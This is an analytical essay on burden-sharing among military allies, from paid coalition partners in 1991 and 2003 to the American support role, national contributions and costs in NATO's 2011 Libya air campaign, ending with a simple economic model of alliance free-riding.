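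The usual reply is that many willing governments cannot afford to send troops. Henke describes contingents from developing countries arriving without rifles, helmets or suitable shoes. Burundi gave its backers a twenty-page list of what it needed for the African Union's mission in Somalia, from bulldozers to night-vision goggles. If each state must pay for what it sends, poor countries can seldom join, however strongly they support the cause.

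Both arguments are right about some payments. The reply works well for transport, boots and armour, which a government can use only by taking part, but badly for debt relief and trade status, which would be just as welcome without a war. By that test, the East Timor fund and most of the Czech money were help for willing partners, while Bulgaria's new trade status looks like a purchase. Egypt is harder to place because it had strong reasons of its own to oppose Iraq, but its debt relief went far beyond the cost of sending two divisions.

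A second worry is that paid partners fight badly. They may avoid danger to protect their profit, and a pivotal state short of partners can hardly punish them. But soldiers in many poorer countries compete for these deployments because the allowances exceed their normal pay, so they have good reason to avoid being sent home. Henke leaves the question open. Allied casualty figures from 1991 cannot settle it because they combine unpaid contingents such as Britain's with subsidised ones such as Egypt's.

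### Where money did not cover the risk

The African Union mission in Somalia, which began in 2007, shows that payment can draw states into even a very dangerous mission. The United States and the European Union spent more than $2 billion on it while keeping their own troops out. The EU paid for soldiers' allowances and compensation for death and disability, while the United States mostly provided equipment and training. By 2019, when Henke published her study, it was the deadliest mission the African Union had run, yet six countries had taken part. Their governments and many of their soldiers evidently found the terms acceptable, although compensation for a death goes to the family, not the soldier who took the risk.

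Money worked less well where joining threatened the government itself. Aid would have helped King Hussein of Jordan in 1990 by making up for some of his country's lost trade, but siding openly with the United States might have set off an uprising against him, and payment could not remove that risk. He took about $1 billion for cooperating quietly and stayed out of the coalition.

Turkey is the clearest example of a state refusing payment to join a coalition. In 2003 the United States wanted to send about 60,000 troops through Turkey to invade Iraq from the north. It offered a $4 billion grant, which Turkey could exchange for $34 billion in cheap loans, along with $2 billion in military aid, $1 billion worth of oil from Turkey's neighbours and better access to American markets. The Turkish parliament rejected the deployment on 1 March.

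Turkish leaders had learned from the previous war that losses can continue long after aid stops, and they had tried to get $25 billion to $30 billion, according to Oxford Business Group's *Iraq War Bill Tallied as IMF Loans USD701m* (2010). After the invasion, Deutsche Bank estimated that the war had cost Turkey only about $3.5 billion. If that was right, the grant alone would have covered the loss. But nobody could have promised members of parliament in March that the cost would be so low, and a larger grant would not have protected them from voters who opposed the war.

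## What the United States supplied in Libya

NATO's air war against Yugoslavia in 1999 had already shown how far European air forces depended on the American one. Greenleaf (2013), in *The Air War in Libya*, counts more than 38,000 sorties in 78 days. Allies other than the United States flew 15,000 of them, which left the American share at about 60%, and guided weapons still ran short. Mueller notes that in Bosnia four years earlier, many of the participating air forces had found they had little or no ability to drop guided bombs. The smaller European air forces then bought guided bombs and the pods that aim them. By 2011 countries such as Denmark and Norway could hit small targets precisely, but the European allies still had too few tankers, surveillance aircraft and trained analysts to keep their bombers busy.

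### From cruise missiles to a supporting role

In March 2011 American and British ships and submarines fired Tomahawk cruise missiles at Libyan radars, communications sites and anti-aircraft missile batteries. By 28 March American forces had used 199 Tomahawks, which would cost more than $250 million to replace. Three B-2 bombers flew from Missouri to attack 45 hardened aircraft shelters near Sirte. American Growler aircraft jammed Libyan radars, and F-16s carried missiles that home in on a radar's signal. By 23 March an American admiral was calling Libya's fixed missile sites "a negligible threat".

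The Europeans may not have needed all this help. French pilots had struck before the first Tomahawk landed, and Mueller concludes that planners overestimated Libya's air defences and that the cruise missiles gave less value for money than most of the operation. Greenleaf, however, thinks even Qaddafi's antiquated system would have daunted the Europeans on their own. Nobody could be sure in March which Libyan radars worked, and a government will find it easier to send six aircraft if someone else has already bombed the missile sites. Without the Americans, the Europeans would probably have had to accept more danger or fly less.

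By the Pentagon's count on 28 March, the United States had flown 370 of the 735 strike sorties, about half, though some accounts credit it with the vast majority in this phase. It had flown 983 of the 1,602 sorties of all kinds. Its share was higher in the first days, before other air forces arrived in strength, and sortie counts exclude missiles fired from ships.

Within days of the handover to NATO on 31 March, the United States put its ground-attack aircraft on standby, available if Lieutenant-General Charles Bouchard, the Canadian commanding the operation, asked for them. An American, Lieutenant General Ralph Jodice, ran the air campaign under him. The rebels had been advancing but were soon retreating towards Ajdabiya, the last town before Benghazi. Greenleaf cites participants who thought the campaign lost momentum in the handover. That is plausible, but the weather was also poor in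 April, and Qaddafi's soldiers had begun to discard their uniforms and military vehicles to look like rebels.

The United States continued some attacks after the handover to NATO. On 21 April it announced that two armed Predator drones would join the operation. By late August, according to Pentagon figures that Mueller cites, American aircraft had flown 1,210 strike sorties under NATO command and released weapons on 262 of them. Another count in the same book gives only about 100 American "offensive counterair" sorties, NATO's term for ground attack, over the whole seven months. The Pentagon's figure is probably higher because it included armed flights against air defences, which NATO listed separately. American F-16s and jamming aircraft still flew most of those missions after the handover, with help from Italian Tornados.

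### One strike from start to finish

Suppose NATO wants to destroy an ammunition store outside Misrata in May 2011, and a Danish F-16 based in Sicily will drop the bomb.

Before planning an attack on a building, planners need to know what is in it. They might learn this from a satellite, an intercepted radio message or a photograph taken by a high-flying aircraft. The United States flew most of the surveillance flights over Libya, though France and Britain also had surveillance aircraft there. Analysts then build a target folder with images of the site, its exact coordinates, an estimate of the harm a bomb might do nearby, advice on which weapon to use, and the reason the target matters. Each folder takes about 133 hours of work. The US Air Force's targeting centre produced 78% of all such material during the first phase, and most of the expertise remained American afterwards. At first NATO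 could not use many of the American folders because they contained secret images that the United States would not release.

Because NATO governments had ordered commanders to cause no civilian casualties, specialists then estimated what the blast could reach and lawyers reviewed the plan. NATO largely borrowed the American method for these estimates, and American specialists eventually worked in the operations room. Bouchard, not the United States, approved the targets, and each country had a representative, known as a red-card holder, who could refuse to let its aircraft take part.

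Next, staff at the air operations centre at Poggio Renatico, in northern Italy, add the attack to the daily flying schedule and assign the F-16 a time, a route, a weapon and a tanker. This work was multinational, but it relied on American reinforcements and suffered from incompatible equipment. Greenleaf, an American officer who watched the centre at work, describes a separate building where American liaison officers could reach their own secure network but could not communicate with the operations room a few hundred yards away, so messengers walked between the two.

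The Danish pilot needs to refuel on the way to Libya. The tanker is probably American and has flown two hours or more from Morón in Spain or Istres in France. It may circle off the Libyan coast for another five or six hours while other aircraft refuel from it in turn. On a mission of that length, a KC-135, the main American tanker, could supply about 100,000 pounds of fuel.

A pilot over Misrata had to identify the target again, since a family might have moved in next door or a lorry might have pulled up outside. The F-16's own targeting pod might be enough to identify a building. Moving vehicles were harder, especially once both sides were driving Toyotas. Airborne controllers could direct a pilot to them, and Phinney, a deputy director of the air campaign, recalls that American Predators regularly marked targets with a laser for other countries' jets. In some areas crews could decide for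 themselves whether to attack. Elsewhere they needed permission from the operations centre, and Greenleaf reports that aircraft often flew home short of fuel after waiting more than half an hour for it.

If all is well, the Danish pilot releases the bomb. This is the most European part of the attack, because the pilot, the aircraft and the final judgement are all Danish. Such judgements mattered, and Phinney describes one crew that steered a laser-guided bomb away from its target when a civilian approached. The bomb might still be American, since the United States was restocking its allies' bombs by the summer.

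After an attack, someone has to find out whether it worked. A photograph can show a hole in the roof, but it takes more analysis to tell whether the enemy can still use the site, and still more to judge the effect on his supply system. NATO often had too few people and too little equipment to do more than identify the visible damage. Greenleaf says that poor surveillance in the opening phase had already led to repeat attacks on targets that might have been out of action. Each unnecessary attack used up a bomb, fuel and a place in the schedule.

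NATO's statistics would show the whole episode as one Danish strike sortie.

### What the percentages measure

Published figures for the American contribution differ by a factor of three, mostly because they count different things. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NATO's Lessons From Libya* (2013), based largely on Jodice's account, measures refuelling by capacity, while Greenleaf counts missions. The table separates the two phases.

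| What is counted | Phase | American share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sorties | American-led, to 28 March | 61% | Mueller |
| Strike sorties | American-led, to 28 March | 50% | Mueller |
| Strike missions, US Air Force only | American-led | 40% | Mueller |
| Refuelling, US Air Force only | American-led | 79% | Mueller |
| Airborne reconnaissance, US Air Force only | American-led | 50% | Mueller |
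| All sorties | NATO-led | Nearly 27% | Mueller |
| Refuelling and surveillance missions | NATO-led | 80% | Greenleaf |
| Refuelling capacity | NATO-led | Nearly 70% | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| Airborne command and control | NATO-led | 25% | Greenleaf |
| Aircraft taking part | NATO-led | About 40% or 50% | Mueller; Greenleaf |

Some of the disagreements can be reconciled. Greenleaf attributes 25% of the sorties in the NATO phase to the United States, while Mueller gives the same figure for the US Air Force alone. The Navy and Marines flew another 2%. The two refuelling figures can both be right, because tankers differ in size and the amount of fuel delivered varies widely between missions.

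One press report put the American share of sorties at 75% without specifying the type of sortie. That cannot be the share of all sorties in either phase. It falls between the two refuelling figures, so the reporter may have mistaken the share of support flights for the share of all sorties.

The United States flew about 7,100 sorties under NATO, of which more than 4,200 were refuelling flights. Another 1,500 suppressed air defences or jammed radars and radios. Drones flew about 450, and reconnaissance aircraft about 200. About 250 more carried out information operations, such as dropping leaflets and broadcasting to Qaddafi's troops. Only about 100, or little more than 1%, were ground-attack flights.

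The reconnaissance figure is much smaller than the 80% in the table, but one surveillance aircraft can watch a large area for hours, and neither number includes satellites. A commander would notice losing a single day's flight by the only aircraft of its type far more than losing one fighter.

### Not enough people to choose the targets

Before the war, the air headquarters at Poggio Renatico had about 94 people, whose job was to watch over allied airspace in peacetime. Running a bombing campaign required roughly 400. Phinney says that the headquarters never received more than 75% of the staff it asked for, and that some who came lacked the right training. Countries also set their own tours of duty, so people arrived late, left early and took what they had learned with them.

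The worst shortage was in intelligence. When President Obama announced that the United States would take a supporting role, American officials did not at first send the trained people NATO needed, and much of the American intelligence that NATO's analysts relied on was also missing. The American colonel running the intelligence division wrote a blunt email about what would happen without more help. It spread through the Pentagon, well beyond its intended recipients, and it helped. American reservists had already begun arriving at Poggio Renatico, some of them after finding creative ways to get orders and funding.

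Estimates of how long the shortage lasted vary with the standard used. One senior officer told Mueller's researchers that Jodice had all the necessary tools by the beginning of May. According to Phinney, NATO could not attack quickly and effectively across the country until mid-June, and other officers thought the intelligence division matured only in midsummer. By any of these estimates, NATO fought for at least a month without a fully working system for choosing targets.

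The United States did not have many targeting specialists to spare either. It had let that workforce shrink, and during the first phase it relied on volunteers from the Air National Guard, part of its reserve forces. Training one specialist takes 14 to 16 months, twice as long as the NATO operation lasted, so more money could not have filled the gap in time.

Greenleaf repeats the often-quoted claim that planners designed the air operation for 300 sorties a day but the allies struggled to fly 150. Phinney's total of 26,500 sorties over 218 daily schedules gives an even lower average of about 120 a day, including about 45 strike sorties. The allies had averaged nearly 490 a day over Kosovo.

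The centre may not have been solely to blame for these numbers. Jodice kept asking governments for more aircraft, though he knew he would not get them. Crews and aircraft also wore out over the summer, which reduced the number of flights. The figure of 300 was a planning figure for a centre that in practice worked out of trailers left over from the Kosovo war.

The contributors to Mueller's book disagree about what limited the campaign most. Robert Owen, who studied the American effort, says it was the supply of tanker aircraft, while Christopher Chivvis and Mueller emphasise intelligence. Owen's case is strongest for the first days, when American planners asked for every tanker available and planned the attacks around the number they received. Intelligence was probably the tighter limit after NATO took over and the obvious fixed targets were gone, because extra fuel does little to help a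 pilot who has no approved target.

Jodice recalled that the large surveillance aircraft each flew no more than eight hours a day, and he estimated that surveillance was fully effective only about a third of the time. He thought that, partly as a result, NATO probably never had more than four fighters attacking targets over Libya at once.

### Bombs and volunteers

NATO used only guided weapons in Libya. Press reports of a possible shortage appeared in mid-April, two weeks after the alliance took command, and by early June several countries were running out. The United States refilled their stocks. Jodice thought it unrealistic to expect small countries to keep months' worth of such weapons. That is reasonable for any one country, since guided bombs are expensive and most years pass without a war. But if every small country keeps only a few, the alliance depends on the American stockpile,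 and the United States can decide which wars continue.

American tankers were more plentiful than European ones but still hard to spare. Most belonged to part-time reserve units. *Operation Unified Protector integrated operations* (Dermer 2011) describes how 19 units from around the United States formed a single volunteer force, nicknamed the Calico Wing. Nearly half of the aircrews changed every week. By mid-July, according to Mueller, volunteers were running short, so the Air Force moved full-time crews and aircraft from the Middle East to Spain and called up reservists to replace them. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had priority for many of the same aircraft, so if either had gone badly that summer, the Libyan campaign might have lost its aerial refueling.

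### How 1% of the flights can hold up the rest

A country's share of strikes is a fair guide to whose pilots were over the target. But strikes are only the last step in an air operation, so that share is a bad way to judge what would have happened if the country had withdrawn.

A rough calculation shows that NATO's strikes depended more on American tankers than on American attack aircraft and drones. NATO flew about 45 strike sorties a day. If the United States had withdrawn only its attack aircraft and drones, the campaign would have lost two or three flights a day. Its tankers did 70% to 80% of the refuelling. Without them, only 9 to 13 strike sorties a day could have gone ahead, assuming that every strike aircraft needed fuel on the way and that the remaining tankers split their work as before.

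In reality the loss would have been smaller, because the Europeans would have adapted. They could have flown more from aircraft carriers, kept fewer jets waiting in the air for targets, or moved fighters closer to Libya. But Jodice's staff searched hard for tanker bases nearer the fighting and found none suitable, because the airfields had too little fuel or parking space or were open only to civilian flights. With fewer tankers, surveillance aircraft would also have spent less time in the air and found fewer targets for the fighters that did arrive.

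Leon Panetta, the American defence secretary, told an audience in Brussels in October 2011 that without American capabilities the operation "would not have gotten off the ground or been sustained". The shortages he listed included targeting specialists, munitions, tankers and surveillance aircraft, according to a report of the speech by the American military command for Africa (AFRICOM, 2011). Panetta had a reason to put it strongly, since he wanted Europeans to spend more on defence, as had his predecessor, Robert Gates.

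Mueller agrees that the other countries could not have run this campaign without a major American role, but he thinks they might have managed a smaller, less discriminating and probably much more expensive air intervention largely on their own. Whether it would have saved the rebels is uncertain. His seems the better reading of the evidence, at least on the military side. The first French attack, which helped stop the advance on Benghazi, involved only a handful of aircraft, but the following seven months are much harder to imagine without American tankers. Some of the participating countries would also have refused to join a coalition without the United States.

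Mueller also questions whether the dependence was a fault. NATO's founders meant to tie American and European defence together and did not design the alliance to fight without its largest member. Duplicating every American tanker would be wasteful if the United States always took part, but it may be unwilling or busy elsewhere. Even in Libya, where the United States wanted the operation to succeed and had pressed for NATO to run it, its decision to step back left the headquarters short of analysts in the first weeks.

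### What Europe has bought since

NATO fairly quickly merged its two regional air commands into one at Ramstein, in Germany, with a permanent staff meant to be ready for a war like the one in Libya. By 2013 its members were also discussing, but had not agreed to, a rule that no country should supply more than half of any one capability. The American share of refuelling in Libya was well above that limit.

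Europe has improved most in tankers. A group of European countries now shares a fleet based on the Airbus A330 airliner. The fleet received its first tanker in 2020, and Sweden and Denmark joined in 2025, bringing the planned total to twelve. France has ordered fifteen tankers of the same type, and Britain has access to fourteen.

Europe has a little over forty tankers in service or on order, while the US Air Force has more than 400. In 2011 the allies other than the United States sent about 13. If those 13 did 20% to 30% of the refuelling, the whole campaign needed the equivalent of 43 to 65. Europe's new tankers carry more fuel than a KC-135, so it could now come close to refuelling a campaign the size of Libya's by itself if it sent nearly all of them. It could not do so while also fighting, or preparing to fight, somewhere else.

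Progress in surveillance has been slower and less independent of the United States. NATO has had five large surveillance drones ready for use in Sicily since 2021, but they are a version of the American Global Hawk. That same year, Britain retired the Sentinel radar aircraft it had flown over Libya. In November 2025, a group of NATO members dropped a plan to replace the alliance's ageing airborne radar aircraft with six American-made E-7s, after the United States pulled out of the joint purchase. NATO therefore entered 2026 with the same type of radar aircraft it had used over Libya and no agreed replacement.

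Intelligence remains the hardest part to replace, because much of it comes from satellites and people who take years to train. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week while it pressed the Ukrainian government to negotiate with Russia. European governments kept sharing theirs, but they had no full substitute for what the Americans withheld.

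## Which allies bombed Libya, which stayed out, and who paid

Eight of NATO's 28 members bombed Libya in 2011: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Canada, Denmark, Norway and Belgium. So did the United Arab Emirates, which is not a NATO member. Several other countries patrolled the sky or the sea without attacking ground targets. The rest of the alliance, including Germany and Poland, stayed out of the fighting and paid almost nothing toward it.

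### Who struck and who only patrolled

During the war NATO published a daily total of sorties but did not break it down by country. The figures below come from the national chapters of Mueller's book, which rely mostly on what each air force or government released. A dash means the chapters give no comparable figure.

| Country | Strikes or weapons | Sorties of all kinds |
|---|---|---|
| France | About 3,100 offensive sorties; more than 1,140 guided weapons by the end of September | Nearly 5,600 |
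| Britain | About 1,400 guided weapons by 24 October | – |
| United States | 463 strike sorties before NATO took command; 1,210 from then to late August, with weapons released on 262 | More than 8,300 |
| Denmark | 923 guided weapons | 1,288 |
| Norway | 588 guided weapons | 615 |
| Belgium | 473 guided weapons | 620 |
| Italy | Air force destroyed 534 of its 618 assigned aim points | More than 7% of the coalition's total |
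| Canada | More than 10% of NATO's strike missions | – |
| United Arab Emirates | Air patrols at first, strikes later | About 800 combat missions |

The allies' ranking depends on which measure is used. France puts its own share at 35% of offensive missions but 20% of strikes, presumably because many of its pilots found nothing they could safely attack. The French weapons count also excludes the army helicopters that flew from ships off the coast and destroyed another 614 targets, many of them pickup trucks.

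Denmark's figure is the most surprising, because with six F-16s, two of them in reserve, it released about two-thirds as many guided weapons as the whole Royal Air Force. This was partly because the Danish and Norwegian governments gave clear guidance on which targets were acceptable and let their officers in the operations centre approve each one, so their pilots could act while other countries were still seeking permission. A Danish general told Mueller's researchers that Belgian, Dutch or Norwegian pilots could have matched his if their governments had given them the same opportunity. Norway's total is lower partly because it withdrew at the start of August, three months before the campaign ended.

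The Dutch government also sent six F-16s but forbade them to attack ground targets. They flew 591 sorties, at first only to enforce the no-fly zone. From mid-May they also filmed front lines and suspected military sites with their targeting cameras, and Jodice later judged them more useful for this than they would have been as bombers. When Denmark ran low on bombs, the Netherlands gave it bomb bodies and fuzes for bombs that were dropped on Libya.

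Sweden's parliament approved eight Gripen fighters three days after the formal request arrived. It also barred them from ground attack. From late June the Gripens did about a third of the operation's tactical reconnaissance. Spain and Turkey helped enforce the no-fly zone or the arms embargo, Greece lent bases, and Bulgaria and Romania each sent a frigate. Jordan's most visible contribution was flying in aid and flying out the wounded.

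Sortie counts understate Qatar's contribution more than any other country's. Its six Mirages mostly patrolled over eastern Libya alongside French ones, and reportedly attacked ground targets only near the end. But those six were half of Qatar's fighters, and it also sent both of its large transport aircraft. No other participant committed as large a share of its air force. Qatar had perhaps 50 to 150 soldiers on the ground at any one time, training the rebels, though after the war its chief of staff put the number at "hundreds in every region". UN investigators heard in Benghazi that about 20 flights had brought military supplies from Qatar, despite the arms embargo. Qatar replied that the weapons were for its own personnel.

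### Germany and Poland

After abstaining at the UN, Germany took its ships in the Mediterranean out of NATO command and withdrew its crew members from the alliance's radar aircraft. Chancellor Angela Merkel said that she shared the resolution's aims and that abstaining did not make Germany neutral. Her foreign minister, Guido Westerwelle, feared that air attacks would fail and draw the attackers into a ground war. Critics suspected that both were thinking about the state election in Baden-Württemberg, which took place ten days after the UN vote and which Merkel's party lost. The government could have had both motives. The constitution did not require Germany to stay out, because the Constitutional Court had ruled in 1994 that German forces could join military operations abroad.

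Despite its withdrawal, Germany gave its allies some support. Its transport aircraft, working for a shared European airlift command, carried supplies to the Belgian and Dutch detachments, and German air force staff already stationed in Sardinia fed the Dutch. The German parliament also agreed in late March to send up to 300 people to work on radar flights over Afghanistan, so that allies could use their own crews elsewhere.

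Poland owned 48 modern F-16s, the same type of aircraft that Denmark used. Its prime minister, Donald Tusk, gave political reasons for staying out. He complained of European hypocrisy, since European governments had courted Qaddafi until shortly before they bombed him.

Either government could have stopped NATO from taking over, because the alliance acts only by consensus, but neither did. Christopher Chivvis, writing in Mueller's volume, calls the result a coalition within the alliance and says it had the lowest participation rate of any NATO intervention. Consensus makes this outcome easier to reach than a vote would, because a doubtful member can satisfy its allies by not objecting and its voters by sending nothing. Under NATO's funding rule, staying silent also costs it no money.

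### What each government paid

Each participant paid for its own fuel, weapons, deployment and repairs. No one drew up a common bill, and each government that published a cost decided what to include. The dollar figures in the table are approximate.

| Country | Bill | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $1.1 billion | Operations, munitions and some aid, including more than $250 million to replace Tomahawk missiles |
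| France | €300–350 million ($420–490 million), to the end of September | Extra costs, such as munitions, fuel and deployment allowances |
| Britain | £212 million ($340 million) | £145 million of extra operating costs and £67 million to replace munitions |
| Italy | €150 million ($210 million) | The military campaign, without lost civilian revenue |
| Denmark | $57 million | Extra costs, mainly munitions |
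| Norway | $55 million | The government's figure for its operations |
| Netherlands | About $45 million | Extra air and naval costs, projected from a three-month estimate |
| Belgium | $43 million | Net cost of air and naval operations |

Most of these are incremental costs, which leave out what a country would have spent anyway. For Denmark, that was $52 million of its $109 million total, spent on salaries, training and maintenance.

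The United States spent more than half of its money for the Libya campaign in the first week. Press reports cited by Mueller put the cost of that week at $600 million and later costs at about $2 million a day. At that rate, the remaining seven months would have cost roughly $440 million, bringing the total close to the official figure. After the opening attack, the American contribution required fairly little new spending, though the other air forces could hardly have flown without American tankers and surveillance.

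The extra costs of the Libya campaign were a larger share of defence spending in several smaller countries than in the United States. They came to about 1.3% of annual defence spending in Denmark, about 0.8% in Norway and Belgium, 0.4% in the Netherlands, and less than 0.2% in the United States.

Governments also found the money in different ways. The British Treasury paid from its reserve, so the Ministry of Defence did not have to cut other programmes. The Obama administration never asked Congress for extra funds, so the Pentagon had to cover the cost from its existing budget. Some costs did not appear in the published figures. Dutch pilots spent so many hours on patrol that their skill at ground attack declined, and their government had to pay for additional training.

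Italy also paid as a host. It opened seven air bases to the coalition, which kept about 200 aircraft there on average, and its air force's logistics command handled about twenty times more fuel than usual. One base, at Trapani in Sicily, shared its runway with a civilian airport, and the national and regional governments promised the airport's operator €12 million in compensation for the disruption. Italy's air traffic control company also lost fees as flights to Africa fell by 22%. Other countries' pilots used the Italian bases to save fuel and flying time, which shifted some of their countries' costs to Italy.

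### Paying twice

Each government that joined the Libya campaign paid for its own operation, sent its people into danger and made its country a possible target. Governments that stayed out avoided both the cost and the risk. Germany did not fight in the Gulf War but gave the United States $6.6 billion for it in 1991, whereas it owed nothing extra for Libya.

The danger turned out to be small, but the governments could not know this when they volunteered. On the first day a Libyan missile battery detected the French aircraft and tried to engage them, but they were out of range. The coalition later lost one American F-15E, whose crew survived. The helicopter crews took greater risks because they attacked from close range. In July Qaddafi threatened to attack homes and offices in Europe in revenge for the bombing. He never managed it, but the governments taking part had to guard against such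 attacks.

Italy was also exposed to migration from Libya. Qaddafi's government had been helping Italy stop migrants from crossing the Mediterranean, and in 2010 only 346 people reached Italy by sea from Libya. In 2011 more than 28,000 did. The monthly number fell from about 5,000 in August to 62 in September, after the rebels took Tripoli. Italian officials also worried that terrorists might be among the arrivals. Staying out of the war would not have prevented much of this, because the boats would have headed for the nearest European coast during any long war in Libya. Turkey had also lent bases and suffered losses during the Gulf War, but donors had promised it aid, and the 2011 coalition had no such programme for Italy.

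### Gates's complaint and the replies

Robert Gates, the American defence secretary, used his last policy speech, in Brussels on 10 June 2011, to attack this division of labour. Gates (2011) said in *Text of Speech by Robert Gates on the Future of NATO* that every ally had voted for the mission, but fewer than half had taken part and fewer than a third had been willing to join the strikes. He described an alliance split between members who bore the burdens and members who enjoyed the protection "but don't want to share the risks and the costs".

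His count of the allies that carried out strikes was right, since eight of 28 is 29%. His other figure was slightly low, because twelve allies flew and Bulgaria and Romania sent frigates, which makes 14, exactly half. Saying that every ally "voted for" the mission also overstates how much Germany and Poland supported it.

The absent allies are usually defended on the grounds that many had nothing suitable to send, and Gates himself said that many stayed on the sidelines "simply because they can't". This defence clears the Baltic states of shirking in 2011, but not Germany or Poland, which had the aircraft. Allies that lacked suitable forces can still be criticised for the budgets of earlier years, in which their governments had decided what to buy. By Gates's figures, the European allies cut their defence spending by nearly 15% in the decade after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the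 American share of NATO's military spending rose from about half during the Cold War to more than 75%.

Afghanistan is a better defence of the allies that stayed out. About 40,000 troops from NATO countries other than the United States were serving there when Gates spoke, twice as many as in 2006, and more than 850 had died. Germany had about 5,000 soldiers in Afghanistan and Poland about 2,500, so both were accepting far more danger that summer than anyone flying over Libya. Belgium and the Netherlands were also keeping F-16s there, while Denmark and Norway were not, which helps to explain why the two Nordic air forces could do so much in Libya. The charge that Germany was a free rider in 2011 is much harder to sustain if one counts everything the allies were doing that year rather than Libya alone.

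But Afghanistan cannot be the whole explanation. Belgium kept six F-16s in Kandahar throughout the Libyan war and still sent six more to bomb Libya. France and Britain also fought in both places.

Gates praised Norway and Denmark, which he said had provided 12% of the allied strike aircraft and hit about a third of the targets after eleven weeks. Over the whole war, the two countries released about 1,500 of the roughly 7,600 weapons that the coalition used under NATO command, or a fifth, which is still far more than their size would suggest. Gates said Belgium and Canada had also made major contributions by spending limited budgets on the right training and equipment.

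The speech was somewhat ironic, because Gates had been among the most reluctant members of Obama's cabinet in March, when he warned that a no-fly zone would have to begin with an attack on Libya. His doubts were similar to Westerwelle's. The United States had also withdrawn most of its attack aircraft in April, leaving the strikes to whichever allies were willing.

### The quarrel in Congress

Gates had warned of "dwindling appetite and patience" in Congress for defending allies who spent too little. Congress was then arguing over whether the Libyan war was legal. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to end American involvement in "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress authorises it. The deadline passed on 20 May without a vote.

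On 15 June the White House argued that the law did not apply because American forces were not engaged in hostilities. It said they were mostly supporting other countries, with no troops on the ground and little chance of casualties. The Pentagon's top lawyer and the acting head of the Justice Department office that normally settles such questions had reportedly advised Obama otherwise. His position was factually weak, because American drones and aircraft were still firing at Libyan targets. But it shows that, apart from any savings, the supporting role appealed to a president because he could claim that the country was not really at war while others did most of the bombing.

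The House of Representatives would neither authorise the war nor end American involvement in it. On 3 June it passed a resolution saying that Obama had given no compelling reason for the operation, but rejected another that would have ordered a withdrawal. On 24 June it voted 295 to 123 against authorising the war, then 238 to 180 against a bill to cut off money for American strikes. The funding bill would still have allowed refuelling, surveillance, planning and search and rescue. Some opponents of the war voted against it because it would have approved most of what the United States was doing.

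Members of Congress had less leverage in 2011 than in 1991, when the Pentagon needed a congressional vote to spend the allies' contributions. In 2011 there were no allied contributions to release, and the administration did not ask Congress for money.

### Obama's free riders and NATO's spending pledge

In 2016 Obama made the complaint himself, telling The Atlantic magazine that "free riders aggravate me." He said he had insisted that Europeans and Arabs take a leading part in Libya so that they would not stand by while Americans did all the fighting. He also complained that Nicolas Sarkozy, then the French president, had boasted about France's air raids after the United States had destroyed the air defences. That is unfair to the French pilots who attacked outside Benghazi before the first American missile landed, but it reasonably describes the weeks that followed.

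Obama had also told David Cameron, the British prime minister, that Britain must pay its fair share by spending 2% of its national income on defence. At The Hague in June 2025, NATO's members raised that target to 5% by 2035, with 3.5% for their armed forces and up to 1.5% for related needs such as roads, ports and cyber security. They do not plan to review their progress until 2029. Spain said at once that it could meet its military obligations for much less. NATO estimated that all 32 members would reach 2% in 2025, but that only Poland, Lithuania and Latvia would exceed 3.5%. The pledge may produce more tankers and trained analysts, but it does not oblige anyone to use them in a particular war. In 2011, according to Gates, only the United States, Britain, France, Greece and Albania spent more than 2%. Greece and Albania dropped no bombs on Libya, but Denmark, Norway, Belgium, Canada and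 Italy did, although all five were below the target.

### Libya after the war

NATO ended its operation on 31 October, eleven days after rebels killed Qaddafi. The United States had wanted to finish sooner, but Britain and some other allies had argued for staying while he was at large because they doubted they could easily return if the country fell apart.

No government had agreed to provide security afterwards. The militias that had captured Tripoli kept control of the parts of the city they had taken. Weapons spread south across the Sahara, and in 2013 France sent troops to Mali to stop armed groups that had obtained some of them. Libya had a second civil war from 2014, and the jihadist group Islamic State seized Sirte. The people most exposed to these dangers were Libyans and their neighbours, including those in countries such as Mali that had taken no part in the decision to intervene.

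Mueller counts the duty to rebuild Libya among the costs the coalition avoided, and thinks it would have been harder to avoid if foreign armies had invaded. That is correct for the governments that flew the missions, but the cost of rebuilding remained, so a total that stops in October 2011 understates the cost of the war.

The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee took the opposite view in September 2016, after an inquiry into Britain's part in the war. It accepted that Iraq had made governments reluctant to impose solutions on Libya, but said Britain and France had a particular responsibility to support reconstruction because they had led the intervention. It blamed Cameron for the lack of a coherent strategy. Obama partly agreed, calling the failure to plan for the period after Qaddafi probably his worst mistake, and said he had expected the Europeans, who lived much closer, to do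 more of the follow-up.

It is less clear that a better plan would have worked. Libya's new leaders did not want foreign troops, and the resolution that authorised the war had ruled out an occupation. Camille Grand, who wrote the French chapter in Mueller's book, doubts that a land operation would have handled the consequences much better. The committee makes a stronger case for the narrower point that governments which set out to help overthrow a regime should have settled beforehand who would help to replace it.

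The committee also concluded that the British government had failed to see that the threat to civilians was overstated, and that a limited mission to protect them had drifted into regime change. Mueller, writing before the inquiry, thought a massacre in Benghazi was entirely plausible, though not certain. This disagreement affects the argument about free-riding. If the intervention saved thousands of lives at a few billion dollars, Germany got a result it wanted without paying for it. If it mainly replaced a dictatorship with years of disorder, Germany declined to pay for something it had good reason to doubt.

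When outside governments tried to help with security, they again relied on volunteers. In 2013 Britain, Italy, Turkey and the United States offered to train soldiers for a new Libyan army. Britain planned to take up to 2,000. About 300 arrived at a base near Cambridge in June 2014, and Britain sent them home that November after several committed sexual assaults in the city.

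## Explaining who pays and who fights

Economists had long doubted that criticism could shame allies into doing more, though Gates and Obama spoke as if it might. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) argued in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* that small allies contribute little because that is their best policy, given what a large ally will do anyway. Political scientists later tested this explanation against others in the cases of the Gulf War and Libya, and found that it accounted for the coalition leader's behaviour much better than that of other members.

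### A leader and a partner

In the model, every ally benefits from all of the common effort, no matter who supplies it. Each government contributes until one more unit would cost more than it is worth to its own country, ignoring what that unit would be worth to the other allies.

In an example with two countries, a leader and a partner, let Q be their total effort, with each unit costing 1. Each country's benefit is 2v√Q, where v measures how much it cares about the result. The square root makes each extra unit help less than the one before. The leader's v is 6 and the partner's is 3.

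One more unit is worth about v/√Q to a country. A country acting alone therefore adds units until v/√Q falls to 1, at Q = v². Acting alone, the leader would supply 36 units and the partner 9.

When they act together, the leader still supplies 36 units and the partner supplies nothing. With 36 units already there, another is worth only 3/6 to the partner, or half of what it costs. If the partner paid for 9 units anyway, the total would still be 36, because the leader wants no more than that and would cut its own supply to 27.

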